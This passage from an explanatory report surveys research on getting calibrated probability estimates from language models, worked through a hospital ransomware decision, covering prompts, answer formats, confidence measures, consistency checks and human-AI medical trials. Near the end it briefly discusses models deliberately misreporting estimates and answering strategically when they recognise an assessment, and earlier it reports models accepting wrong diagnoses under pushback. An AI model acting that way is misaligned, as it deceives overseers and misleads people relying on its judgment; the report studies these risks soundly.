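The study could also have missed a small benefit. The margin of error on each estimate was about ±0.011, roughly 5% of a typical score. Some questions also left little room for reasoning, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier.

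Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian instruction led models to imitate the form of the calculation without the substance. The spread of the forecasts supports this. Their standard deviation was 25 percentage points with the Bayesian instruction and 18.5 with the plain request. If the extra spread were unrelated to the outcomes, it would raise the Brier score by 0.250² − 0.185² = 0.028, almost all of the observed increase. Step-by-step reasoning also raised the standard deviation, to 22 points, but didn't make the forecasts worse, so some of that extra spread must have been related to the outcomes.

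Bayes' rule gives the right answer in the hospital example because the probabilities in the table are assumed to be correct. A model that invents a prior and a series of updates can get each of them wrong, and it will become too confident if it counts related facts as separate evidence.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions. These included combinations of the better instructions, prompts from other research, and prompts written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic tools. They also added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt reliably improved the forecasts. A combination of all the promising instructions from research on human judgment did best, at −0.009, but this could easily be due to chance. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the base-rate instruction gave no gain.

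One prompt, written by superforecasters, made forecasts less accurate, raising the Brier score by 0.023. It asked the model for the odds of the event, then for two or three related statements, then for new odds if each of those were true, and finally for an overall judgment. Like the Bayesian instruction, it required the model to produce several extra numbers with no new evidence. Schoenegger and colleagues report similar results for the two reasoning models.

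Reasoning models have improved greatly since o1. They may consider base rates and opposing arguments without being told to, so the instructions would add even less, or they may follow the instructions better. The two forecasting studies score accuracy only on models from 2024 or earlier, and the benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, which covers 2026 models, doesn't score it.

The official can still use the techniques to find facts worth checking. A premortem might produce a story in which criminals get in through the company that services the old scanners, and a key assumptions check might reveal that nobody has tested the backups. The staff can look into both. In the tribe experiment, the matrix made analysts better at identifying which evidence mattered but, if anything, worse at turning it into probabilities. The staff could therefore use a matrix to decide what to verify, but leave it out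 of the fresh prompt for the estimate.

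## Answer formats and measures of confidence

Once the staff have settled on the evidence, they still have to specify in the prompt what kind of answer the model should give. So far they have asked for a percentage, but they could also ask for a range, a rating, a choice or a few sentences, and each of these forms leaves out some information.

| Form of reply | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
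| Number | "3%" | How firm the estimate is |
| Range | "1% to 8%" | The most likely value, and how often the truth should fall inside |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | "1, very low" | The difference between 0.6% and 12% |
| Forced choice | "This hospital is at greater risk than that one" | The size of either risk |
| Free text | "An attack is unlikely" | A number, until someone picks one for "unlikely" |

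Even a whole-number percentage can be too coarse. The average risk in the records is about 0.6% a year, so a model limited to whole numbers has to choose between 0% and 1%.

Ranges can be too narrow, as they often were in the Delphi panels. Asking for several weighted estimates is another way to gauge a model's uncertainty, but it can change the answer. In an experiment by Jhang, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already written changed the error by only 0.05 points, so the increase came from asking for the weights, not from applying them.

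### Ratings and forced choices

Much of the evidence on ratings comes from AI judges, models that grade other models' replies. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four models judge pairs of replies that people had already compared. They recorded the probability each model gave to every possible score, as well as the score it was most likely to write.

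In one study's example, a language model judge's most likely score is 5 out of 5 for both of the stories it compares. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives 3.84 for one story and 3.31 for the other, so the judge does favour one. Across the study, the average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. In one test, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and its average scores were 72% accurate on those pairs.

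Wang and colleagues also compared judges that wrote a brief explanation before their verdict with judges that didn't. The table shows results on one test set. Spread is the average standard deviation of the judge's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy is based on the average verdict.

| Judge and format | Spread with reasoning | Spread without | Accuracy with reasoning, % | Accuracy without, % |
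|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rating | 0.039 | 0.103 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o, forced choice | 0.002 | 0.065 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating | 0.060 | 0.101 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, forced choice | 0.215 | 0.318 | 74.2 | 68.6 |

Reasoning narrowed the spread of probabilities across scores every time, and by more than half for GPT-4o's ratings. Before a judge writes any reasoning, its probabilities cover scores it might reach by different arguments. Once it has written one argument, the score mostly follows from that argument. A narrow spread after reasoning may therefore only reflect the model's commitment to the argument it wrote.

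The study generated one explanation per case, so it doesn't show the effect of combining several reasoned verdicts from the same judge. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 open models that had to pick the better of two replies. One reasoned verdict was right 65.6% of the time on average. A vote over nine reasoned verdicts was right 66.2% of the time, the same as a single verdict without reasoning.

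GPT-4o judged better with forced choices than with ratings, but forced choices were less reliable with small models. On one test, the 7-billion-parameter judge Prometheus 2 was right 82% of the time when it rated replies without reasoning, but only 33% of the time when it had to choose between them. These judges all date from 2024, and grading text is a different task from estimating a risk.

### Reasoning first, formatting second

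Software often needs replies in a strict layout such as JSON, a standard notation with labelled fields. A model writes its tokens in order, so if the layout puts a numerical answer before the reasons, the written reasons can't affect the number. Putting the reasons first lets them affect it, but the model still has to reason and follow the layout at the same time. A common suggestion is therefore to let the model answer freely, then convert the answer to the required layout in a second call.

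*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how strict layouts affect accuracy on mathematics, science and logic questions. Six open models averaged 61.5% when they answered freely and 57.3% when prompted to use a layout. When software also blocked every token that would break the layout, they averaged 55.7%, so most of the loss came from the instruction in the prompt. Formatted answers were usually shorter, and models lost right answers most often where the layout changed the length most, which suggests that the layout was cutting or redirecting their reasoning.

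Using two calls significantly improved on a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and did worse in two. The two-call answers also often beat the free answers, for example by 8 points for Olmo 3.1 32B on the science questions. Removing the burden of formatting can't explain this second gain, but the second call may have given the model another chance to correct or complete its answer.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, had little to gain from a second call because they did slightly better on average when prompted to use a layout. However, GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points when software enforced an XML layout. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra.

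Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend using software to enforce an answer format. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6, a wrong one with probability 0.3 and an unreadable one with probability 0.1. If software blocks the unreadable reply, the chance of the right answer rises to 0.6/0.9, or 67%. Blocking divides the right answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so it can't lower that probability as long as the reasoning stays the same and the format permits the right answer. In a test where models joined the last letters of several names, enforcing the format of the second call raised accuracy in all six models, by about 3 to 6 points.

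The two papers disagree partly because they score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a right answer as wrong if the software can't read it, while Lee and colleagues used other methods to recover answers from badly formatted replies. Enforcing a format clearly makes replies easier to read, but there is less evidence that it improves the answers.

The names test also compared using two calls against asking for a single JSON reply with a reasoning field. Two calls did better for four models and about equally well for a fifth, but Qwen3-8B scored 78% with the single reply and 72% with two calls. Separating the steps is still a sensible default for open models. The official can avoid choosing between the two methods by asking for reasons in ordinary prose and a probability on the last line. The answer then needs no conversion, whereas a second model turning "unlikely" into a number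 would add its own judgment.

### Stated confidence

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it, although for a yes-or-no forecast, the probability the model gives for the event is already a measure of its confidence.

Models' confidence scores tend to bunch around a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and 85% of those answers were right. When the scale started at 60 instead of 0, the scores still clustered near the top, so the models seem to have favoured certain numbers regardless of what the scale meant.

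A scale from 0 to 20 worked somewhat better. Gemini's score rose from 0.74 to 0.79 and GPT-5.2's from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is ideal. A scale from 0 to 5 was the worst. These results are for rating confidence in an answer. The 0 to 20 scale is too coarse for estimating a small risk, because each step is five percentage points and the official couldn't distinguish 3% from 7%. Jhang also found that smaller scales increased the error on probability problems.

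A language model can be less overconfident when it answers in words than when it answers in numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, a 2026 study of one model, found that in situations that called for doubt, the model expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it had the option to abstain, and 80% when it used a numerical scale.

### Three other measures

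Token probabilities show how likely a model is to give a particular reply at the point where it answers. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.78, with the rest going to other tokens, the implied forecast is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.78), or about 7%. Yuan and colleagues read their trained model's forecasts this way.

Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, is a common measure of how uncertain a model is among several options. It is zero when one option has all the probability, 0.33 when two options split it 90% to 10%, and 0.69 when two options are equally likely. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and entropy separates their right answers from their wrong ones much better than stated confidence does.

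Token probabilities depend on wording as well as content, so they can understate a model's confidence in an answer that it could phrase in two ways. They can also be misleadingly high after the model has reasoned its way to one answer, as with the AI judges.

The spread over repeated samples avoids the second weakness because each sample contains fresh reasoning. The staff ask the same question in separate chats and calculate either the standard deviation of the estimates or the share of replies that give the most common answer. This captures only random variation, not the model's systematic errors. It also doesn't measure uncertainty about the event, since ten forecasts of exactly 50% have no spread even though the outcome is as uncertain as it can be.

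Disagreement between base models can reveal some of the errors that one model repeats across samples. The staff should average each model's samples before comparing models, so that sampling noise doesn't look like disagreement. Suppose three models average 3%, 7% and 12% over ten samples each, and the samples have a standard deviation of 4 points. Each average has a sampling error of only about 1.3 points (4/√10), so most of the gap between 3% and 12% comes from differences between the models. Disagreement doesn't reveal mistakes that the models share, and they often share them. It can also exaggerate the uncertainty if one of the models is bad at the task.

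None of these measures is a probability that the estimate is right. Converting one into a probability requires comparing it with outcomes on similar questions. The measurements also need to be taken before anyone argues with the model, because pushback can move different confidence signals in different directions.

### Consistency checks

Some errors in a model's probabilities are detectable before the outcome is known because they break the rules of probability. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and a broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one it includes.

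Suppose the staff put three questions to the model in separate chats:

- Will criminals carry out a successful ransomware attack on the hospital this year? 7%.
- Will the year pass without a successful ransomware attack on the hospital? 88%.
- Will criminals break into the hospital's network this year, for any purpose? 5%.

The first two answers add up to only 95%. If the model bought and sold bets at these prices, someone could pay 7 cents for a bet that returns $1 if there is an attack and 88 cents for one that returns $1 if there is none, spending 95 cents to get a certain $1. The first and third answers also conflict, because the attack requires a break-in. Someone could sell the model the attack bet for 7 cents, buy the break-in bet for 5 cents, and keep the 2 cents. If an attack happened, the $1 from the break-in bet would cover the $1 owed on the attack bet.

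Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this idea into a score based on the profit that a trader could guarantee. If *p* is the probability given to an event and *q* the probability given to its opposite, the score is

−2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)].

The score is zero when *p* + *q* = 1. To allow for noise, the team counts a violation only if the score is at least 0.01, about the score for answers of 50% and 60%. The hospital's answers of 7% and 88% score 0.007, so they would pass. But the second answer implies a 12% risk of attack, nearly double the 7% in the first, so a tolerance that suits general forecasting may be too loose for a rare event.

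Whether the staff ask related questions in one chat or in separate chats also affects how consistent the answers are. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of related forecasts. In separate chats, almost every model broke each of three probability rules in more than half of the sets. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's violations fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B had one in 30. A model that can see its first answer can make the second one fit, so a check within one chat may hide inconsistency.

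Some inconsistency is sampling noise. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs for each question, violations of the rule for broader and narrower events shrank by 53%, and violations of the rules about probabilities that must add up to 1 by 42%. The staff should therefore compare the medians of several answers to each question.

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether consistent forecasters are more accurate. They applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight models from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the correlation between the inconsistency score and the Brier score, so a positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

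| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Broader and narrower events | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check tests whether *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*) equals *P*(*A* and *B*). It predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, while the simplest check correlated with accuracy in the wrong direction on one of them. Better models tend to do better at everything, which explains part of these correlations. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. The conditional check's correlations were clearly stronger than these, but those of the other two checks in the table were not reliably stronger.

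These figures compare whole forecasters, so the official can't use them to judge whether a single estimate is accurate. Passing a check is weak evidence by itself. *Beyond Calibration* points out that a system could pass all its checks on three-way questions by always giving 1/3 to each option and 2/3 to its opposite, without looking at the question. Forcing forecasts to be consistent also didn't reliably improve their accuracy in Paleka's experiments. If the hospital's answers still conflict after averaging, the staff should again compare the reasons behind them.

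### The same protocol on different models

A format or protocol that improves one model's answers can make another's worse. In one of Jhang's tests, models learned that something had happened and then had to give its probability, which should be close to 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one number moved gpt-oss-120b's answers about 11 points further from 100%, but moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's about 4 points closer.

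The broadest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested their 25 open models with 15 protocols for choosing the better of two replies. The protocol with the highest average accuracy, 67.9%, had the model analyse each reply separately before comparing them. Simply asking which reply was better averaged 66.2%. But when each protocol was paired with the models that suited it best, the separate-analysis protocol ranked only seventh. It worked especially well with the ten weakest models, while the ten strongest did better when they first wrote their own grading criteria and a reference answer.

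More elaborate protocols often did worse than asking the plain question. A simulated debate between several roles averaged about 62%, and most other complex designs also did no better than the plain question.

Weaker models tended to gain more from a well-chosen protocol. Using the best protocol for each test raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by an average of 9.4 points and Llama 3.1 405B's by 3.2. Liu and colleagues picked the best protocols on the same questions they used to measure the gains, so all the gains are overstated. The overstatement is probably largest for weak models, because their scores vary more between protocols. Even so, the official's staff shouldn't assume that a protocol that worked on one model in a published study will work on theirs. They should compare it with a plain question on the model they plan to use, and repeat the comparison when they change models.

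## When people rely on the answers in high-stakes decisions

Most of the tests so far scored the model's answers. But someone also has to give the model the facts, interpret its reply and decide what to do. Even a good protocol helps little if the official forgets to mention the scanners or misunderstands the estimate.

### A trial with members of the public

Much of the evidence on how people use these answers comes from medicine. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults to act out ten medical scenarios. In one, a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and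 four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned people to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the last group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to each model. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one while chatting with a participant | Chose the right course of action, alone |
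|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People chatting with the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, but was significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high.

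Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models named a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, and when they did name one, people left it out of their own answers about half the time.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some replies focused on a minor detail, such as a passing mention of Saudi Arabia. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

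People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random.

The models scored 94.9% with complete descriptions written by doctors, who knew which symptoms mattered, so patients could not reach that score just by skipping the chat. The score shows how much useful knowledge the models contained, and therefore how much a better way of drawing out the facts might improve results.

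The team also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to the real participants' scores. The experiments on gradually revealed instructions also used simulated users, so real users may run into problems that did not appear in those experiments.

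### Newer models and rigid formats

Bean's team collected its data between August and October 2024, so the models it tested are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that current models answer health questions much better and that the company has phased out the model used in the study. But one of the researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

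More medical knowledge alone would not have helped the participants much, since the models could already name a relevant condition more than 90% of the time. Newer models might still help by asking better questions or giving clearer advice, but only a trial with real users can show whether they do. A registered Chinese trial, listed by Veeva as *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. It also compares their answers with the guesses they first made without help.

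Replacing conversation with a fixed format can cause other failures. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the emergencies.

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) attribute the failure to the exam-style prompt, which made models choose one of four letters and didn't let them ask clarifying questions. They tested five newer models on an asthma emergency, 25 times with the four letters and 25 times with a free-text reply.

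| Model | Right with a letter | Right in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Across 17 cases, the models were right 70.1% of the time when answering messages written like a patient's and 63.6% of the time in the exam format. Three of the models recommended emergency care in their own words but usually picked the letter for a less urgent option.

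Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and their results with the original prompts were mixed. GPT-5.2 got all 16 versions of the original asthma case right even with the letters, while Claude Opus 4.6 got only seven right. The patient-style tests show that a required format can hide what a model would otherwise recommend, but they consisted of single messages, so they don't show that a conversation works better than a form. If the official's staff ask for a rating, they should also ask for the recommendation in words and look into any conflict between the two.

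### Whether the person or the model should answer first

In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors with an ordinary chatbot did not score significantly better on written cases than doctors without one, and they scored worse than the chatbot alone. This happened even though doctors know what to tell a model and so might be expected to use one better than patients do.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases to test a more structured procedure with 70 doctors. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, then compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. The doctor could then discuss the case with it freely. Doctors were randomly assigned either to see the model's opinion before answering or to answer first, after which they saw its opinion and could revise.

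| Who answered | Average score, % |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the model's opinion | 75 |
| The same doctors after revising | 82 |
| Doctors who saw the model's opinion first | 85 |
| The model alone | 87 |

The difference of about three points between the two orders could be due to chance. But doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. They may have followed the model more closely, which raises scores when the model is more accurate than the doctor.

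Some of the rise from 75% to 82% may come from looking at the case a second time, and the trial had no group that revised without AI to measure this effect. The comparison between 75% and 85% avoids this problem because both groups answered only once.

Everett and colleagues credit the structured procedure with succeeding where ordinary chat had failed. This is plausible, because the unaided doctors scored about the same in both trials, as did the model alone. But the doctors in the later trial were also more used to AI. In that trial 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier one. Separating the two explanations would require a trial that randomly assigned doctors to ordinary chat or the structured procedure.

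The model also failed to work independently when the doctor went first. It received the doctor's answers along with the case and was instructed to ignore them until it had finished its own analysis. In a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model went first, its list matched a doctor's three diagnoses on the same case only 3% of the time. The trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, adds that the model left out the required comparison in 10% of the cases where the doctor went first.

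People can also be swayed by what they see first. Everett's team suspects that doctors give too much weight to an AI opinion that comes before their own, and cites *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of medical imaging, as evidence.

The simplest way to keep the doctor's and the model's judgments independent is to record each one before either sees the other's. The doctor writes down a diagnosis, and a fresh instance of the model receives the case without it. Everett's trial didn't test this arrangement, but its results suggest that telling a model to ignore an opinion doesn't work as well as leaving the opinion out.

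### What a model's agreement is worth

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight models, with and without a doctor's written opinion. An expert opinion increased how often the models listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, although the models may have just copied it from the expert's list. An opinion that omitted the correct diagnosis reduced how often they listed it by 5.4 points on average, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

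The team then had a simulated doctor argue with the models. The table shows how often a model that was wrong accepted the right diagnosis, and how often a model that was right accepted a plausible wrong one.

| Model | Accepted the right diagnosis, % | Accepted a wrong diagnosis, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 97 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86 | 46 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning | 26 | 6 |

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree, and each is equally likely to be right. If GPT-4o then switches to the doctor's view, the chance that the doctor is right is 100/(100 + 97), or 51%, so its agreement is almost no evidence for that view. If GPT-5 with high reasoning switches, the chance is 26/(26 + 6), or 81%. Its agreement is stronger evidence, but it rejects most good arguments as well as most bad ones.

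A doctor who has to share an opinion with a language model can reduce the opinion's influence by saying that it is uncertain. Adding a sentence that said this restored the accuracy GPT-5 had lost to misleading opinions, without reducing the benefit of expert ones.

Repeated sampling also helped. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times. Of the potentially fatal recommendations in the misleading opinions, 32.1% appeared in the models' answers at least once. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs cut this to 5.3% and retained about 73% of the helpful ones. The improvement over a single answer would be smaller, because a single run would repeat fewer than 32.1% of the potentially fatal recommendations.

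Having a person make the final decision doesn't guarantee a better result. Among Everett's doctors who answered before seeing the model's opinion, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. The review *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that people working with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a medical journal article, warns that supervision by doctors may sometimes lower accuracy because doctors can be poor judges of when to trust a model.

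For the hospital, the argument for having a human decide depends less on accuracy. The official is responsible for the money and the patients, and may know facts that are missing from the written evidence. But an official who wants to override the estimate should be able to name such a fact.

### What conversation does better

A form can ask only for facts that its designer thought of, whereas a conversation can follow up on something unexpected.

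In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 388 people. GPT-4 had to learn which articles a person would like, when that person thought stealing bread was acceptable, or what that person believed a valid email address looked like. Some people spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, while others spent up to five minutes writing a description of their views. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new examples.

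GPT-4's open-ended questions led to better predictions than the written descriptions did about articles and email addresses, and to about equally good predictions about stealing bread. People found answering the questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and said the questions raised points they had not thought of. In one of the paper's examples, a reader describes an interest in science but forgets to mention tennis until the model asks about hobbies.

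The team first let people talk to the model freely, but stopped because the model repeated itself or lost track of the task. The method that worked was a compromise in which the model asked one kind of question and the person could answer at any length.

This experiment measured preferences, which people already have even if they struggle to describe them, so it doesn't show that an interview would improve a forecast. But the hospital decision also depends on preferences, such as whether a week without scans would be worse than a leak of patient records. The official may not think about that until someone asks.

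Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, say it is unclear whether a questionnaire or a conversation captures more of what patients know. That probably depends on how well the questionnaire's designer can predict what matters.

Chat also suits questions about an answer the staff have already recorded. The official can ask what a technical term means, or how an attacker would get from a scanner to the patient records, without changing the saved estimates. When a choice is cheap and easy to reverse, a protocol may take more time than a better answer would be worth.

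### Risk assessment, intelligence and military advice

Institutions have further reasons to use a protocol, because other people have to check and defend their judgments. AI risk assessment is one example. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the European Union's code of practice tells developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods to model risks, but doesn't define those methods.

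One proposed method starts from a scenario, such as criminals using an AI model to attack companies. Analysts estimate how often such attacks happen now, how often each step succeeds and how much damage results. Human experts or language models playing experts then estimate how much a more capable AI model would change each figure. A computer simulation combines the estimates into a range for the yearly damage.

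A chat log would be a poor basis for such work because nobody could tell which of the user's messages had shaped the estimate. With a fixed procedure, the institution can ask the same question again when the evidence changes. The workshop's participants generally favoured updating a risk model after important events, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, as well as on fixed dates.

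They also recommended recording the assumptions behind each figure, the supporting evidence, and how confident the analysts are. Suppose the hospital's file states that an estimate assumes criminals can't bypass the hospital's two-step logins. If a report then describes a new way around them, the staff can use the file to find which estimate to revisit, rather than having to remember that it depended on that assumption.

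The record should include disagreement between models. If two models put the hospital's risk at 3% and a third puts it at 12%, reporting only the median of 3% leaves out the most useful warning. The workshop report similarly notes that when risk models are built on different assumptions, their disagreement can show which assumptions matter most. It also recommends that no organisation audit a risk model it helped to build.

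Intelligence and military organisations have used language models mainly to process text. In *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, Caballero and Jenkins (2024) describe Osiris, a CIA tool that thousands of analysts were using by mid-2024. It writes annotated summaries of public information and answers analysts' questions. At that time, the US Space Force had temporarily banned such tools for official work, and the Navy advised against using commercial ones in operations. Both were worried about protecting sensitive data, which is a separate problem from bad advice. Caballero and Jenkins argue that language models should support strategic decisions but not lead them.

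*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) illustrates the weakness of chat as a source of advice. Johansson and Riihonen questioned Microsoft Copilot about military uses of language models. When they repeated a conversation on another day, Copilot listed additional uses for no apparent reason, an inconsistency they call a major concern. Copilot's first answers also confidently stated that language models would be useful in war games, but its answers to further questions acknowledged serious weaknesses. Those weaknesses are real, but the change in Copilot's answers is poor evidence for them, because models often change their answers when a user merely expresses doubt.

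An adviser who brings a commander one chat transcript is therefore presenting one of many conversations that could have happened. Answers from several fresh instances, including dissenting ones, would at least show how much the advice varies. This argument rests on reasoning and on the tests of models described earlier, and none of these sources measures whether military or intelligence decisions improve.

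### What a protocol can't fix

A careful procedure can give a precise answer to the wrong question. If the official asks for the chance of a ransomware attack, ten instances will estimate that, even if the greater danger is a failed software update that shuts down the same systems. This omission is harder to catch than the ambiguous question about ransoms in the Delphi study, which was easy to correct once someone had read the reasons. Here the question is clear, so every answer to it looks sensible.

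Using several base models doesn't remove mistakes they all share. If public reports leave out most attacks on small hospitals, every model trained on those reports may underestimate the risk. Only outside evidence, such as confidential incident records from an insurer, can reveal this error.

A protocol also doesn't stop someone from rerunning it until it gives the answer they want. Suppose the official hopes for an estimate of 5% or less. If single answers are normally distributed with a mean of 7% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, each has a 31% chance of being 5% or less, and ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one such answer. If the official instead runs a ten-member panel each time, the panel's median might have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Each run then has only a 9% chance of giving a median of 5% or less, but ten runs still have a 62%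 chance of producing at least one.

Rewording the evidence between runs makes it easier for an official to get the answer they want, and the official may sincerely see each new version as an improvement. The staff can limit the problem by fixing the number of runs in advance and having someone else log every call, though the log will miss any runs the official made at home.

A model could also misreport its estimate on purpose. This matters most when a panel of AI models assesses the dangers of AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls this circular, because the models are judging systems like themselves. It warns that more capable models may become better at recognising an assessment and answer strategically.

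Asking more instances of the same model wouldn't help, since they could all have the same reason to mislead. Test questions with known answers would help only if the model couldn't tell them from the real ones. Models from different developers, human experts and direct measurements offer some protection, but none can rule out deception.

A procedure can make a guess look like a measurement. "6.3%, the median of 30 independent estimates" sounds more authoritative than "about 6%, I think", even if both come from the same thin evidence. The workshop report makes the same point about very detailed risk models, which can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. It also notes that policymakers may distrust estimates from AI even when they are as accurate as those from people. Readers may therefore trust the same procedure too much or too little, and the best way to tell which is to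 check its record of past accuracy. If no such record exists, anyone who presents the estimate should say so.

### One decision in stages

Suppose the official has to decide whether to move the hospital's old scanners to a separate network. All the figures in this example are invented. The move would cost $150,000 for the year, a successful attack would cost $10 million, and the security team believes that the move would cut the risk of one by a third. It is worth the money if

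*p* × 1/3 × $10 million > $150,000,

where *p* is the chance of a successful attack this year without the move. The threshold is *p* = 4.5%.

The table marks which steps have evidence behind them and which depend mainly on reasoning.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Chat to frame the question | Evidence that a model's questions draw out preferences; reasoning for forecasts |
| Write down a human estimate before seeing the models' | Evidence that opinions influence models; some evidence that AI opinions influence people |
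| Put all the facts into one fixed brief | Strong evidence on tasks with checkable answers; reasoning for forecasts |
| Ask several base models separately | Evidence that averaging reduces random error and that models differ; they also share errors |
| Allow one controlled revision | Strong evidence that missing facts help; weak evidence that exchanging opinions does |
| Have a person decide and give reasons | Reasoning about responsibility; mixed evidence on accuracy |

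The official first asks a model to interview them about the decision, one question at a time, without giving any probabilities. The official had planned to ask only how likely an attack was, but when the model asks what the answer will be used for, the official realises the staff also need to know how much the move would reduce the risk. The interview also raises the question of who services the scanners.

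Next, the official writes down a private estimate of 4%, which would be slightly too low to justify the move. The staff prepare a two-page brief with the end date, the definition of a successful attack, the historical rates and the facts about the hospital's defences. They leave out the official's estimate, the price of the move and the 4.5% threshold, because any of these could hint at a preferred answer.

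The staff send the brief to ten fresh instances of each of three base models, asking for reasons first and a probability on the last line. The models' medians are 2%, 6% and 9%, and the staff had decided beforehand to use the middle one. When they read the reasons, they find that most instances of the first model assumed the scanners were already on a separate network, which wasn't in the brief.

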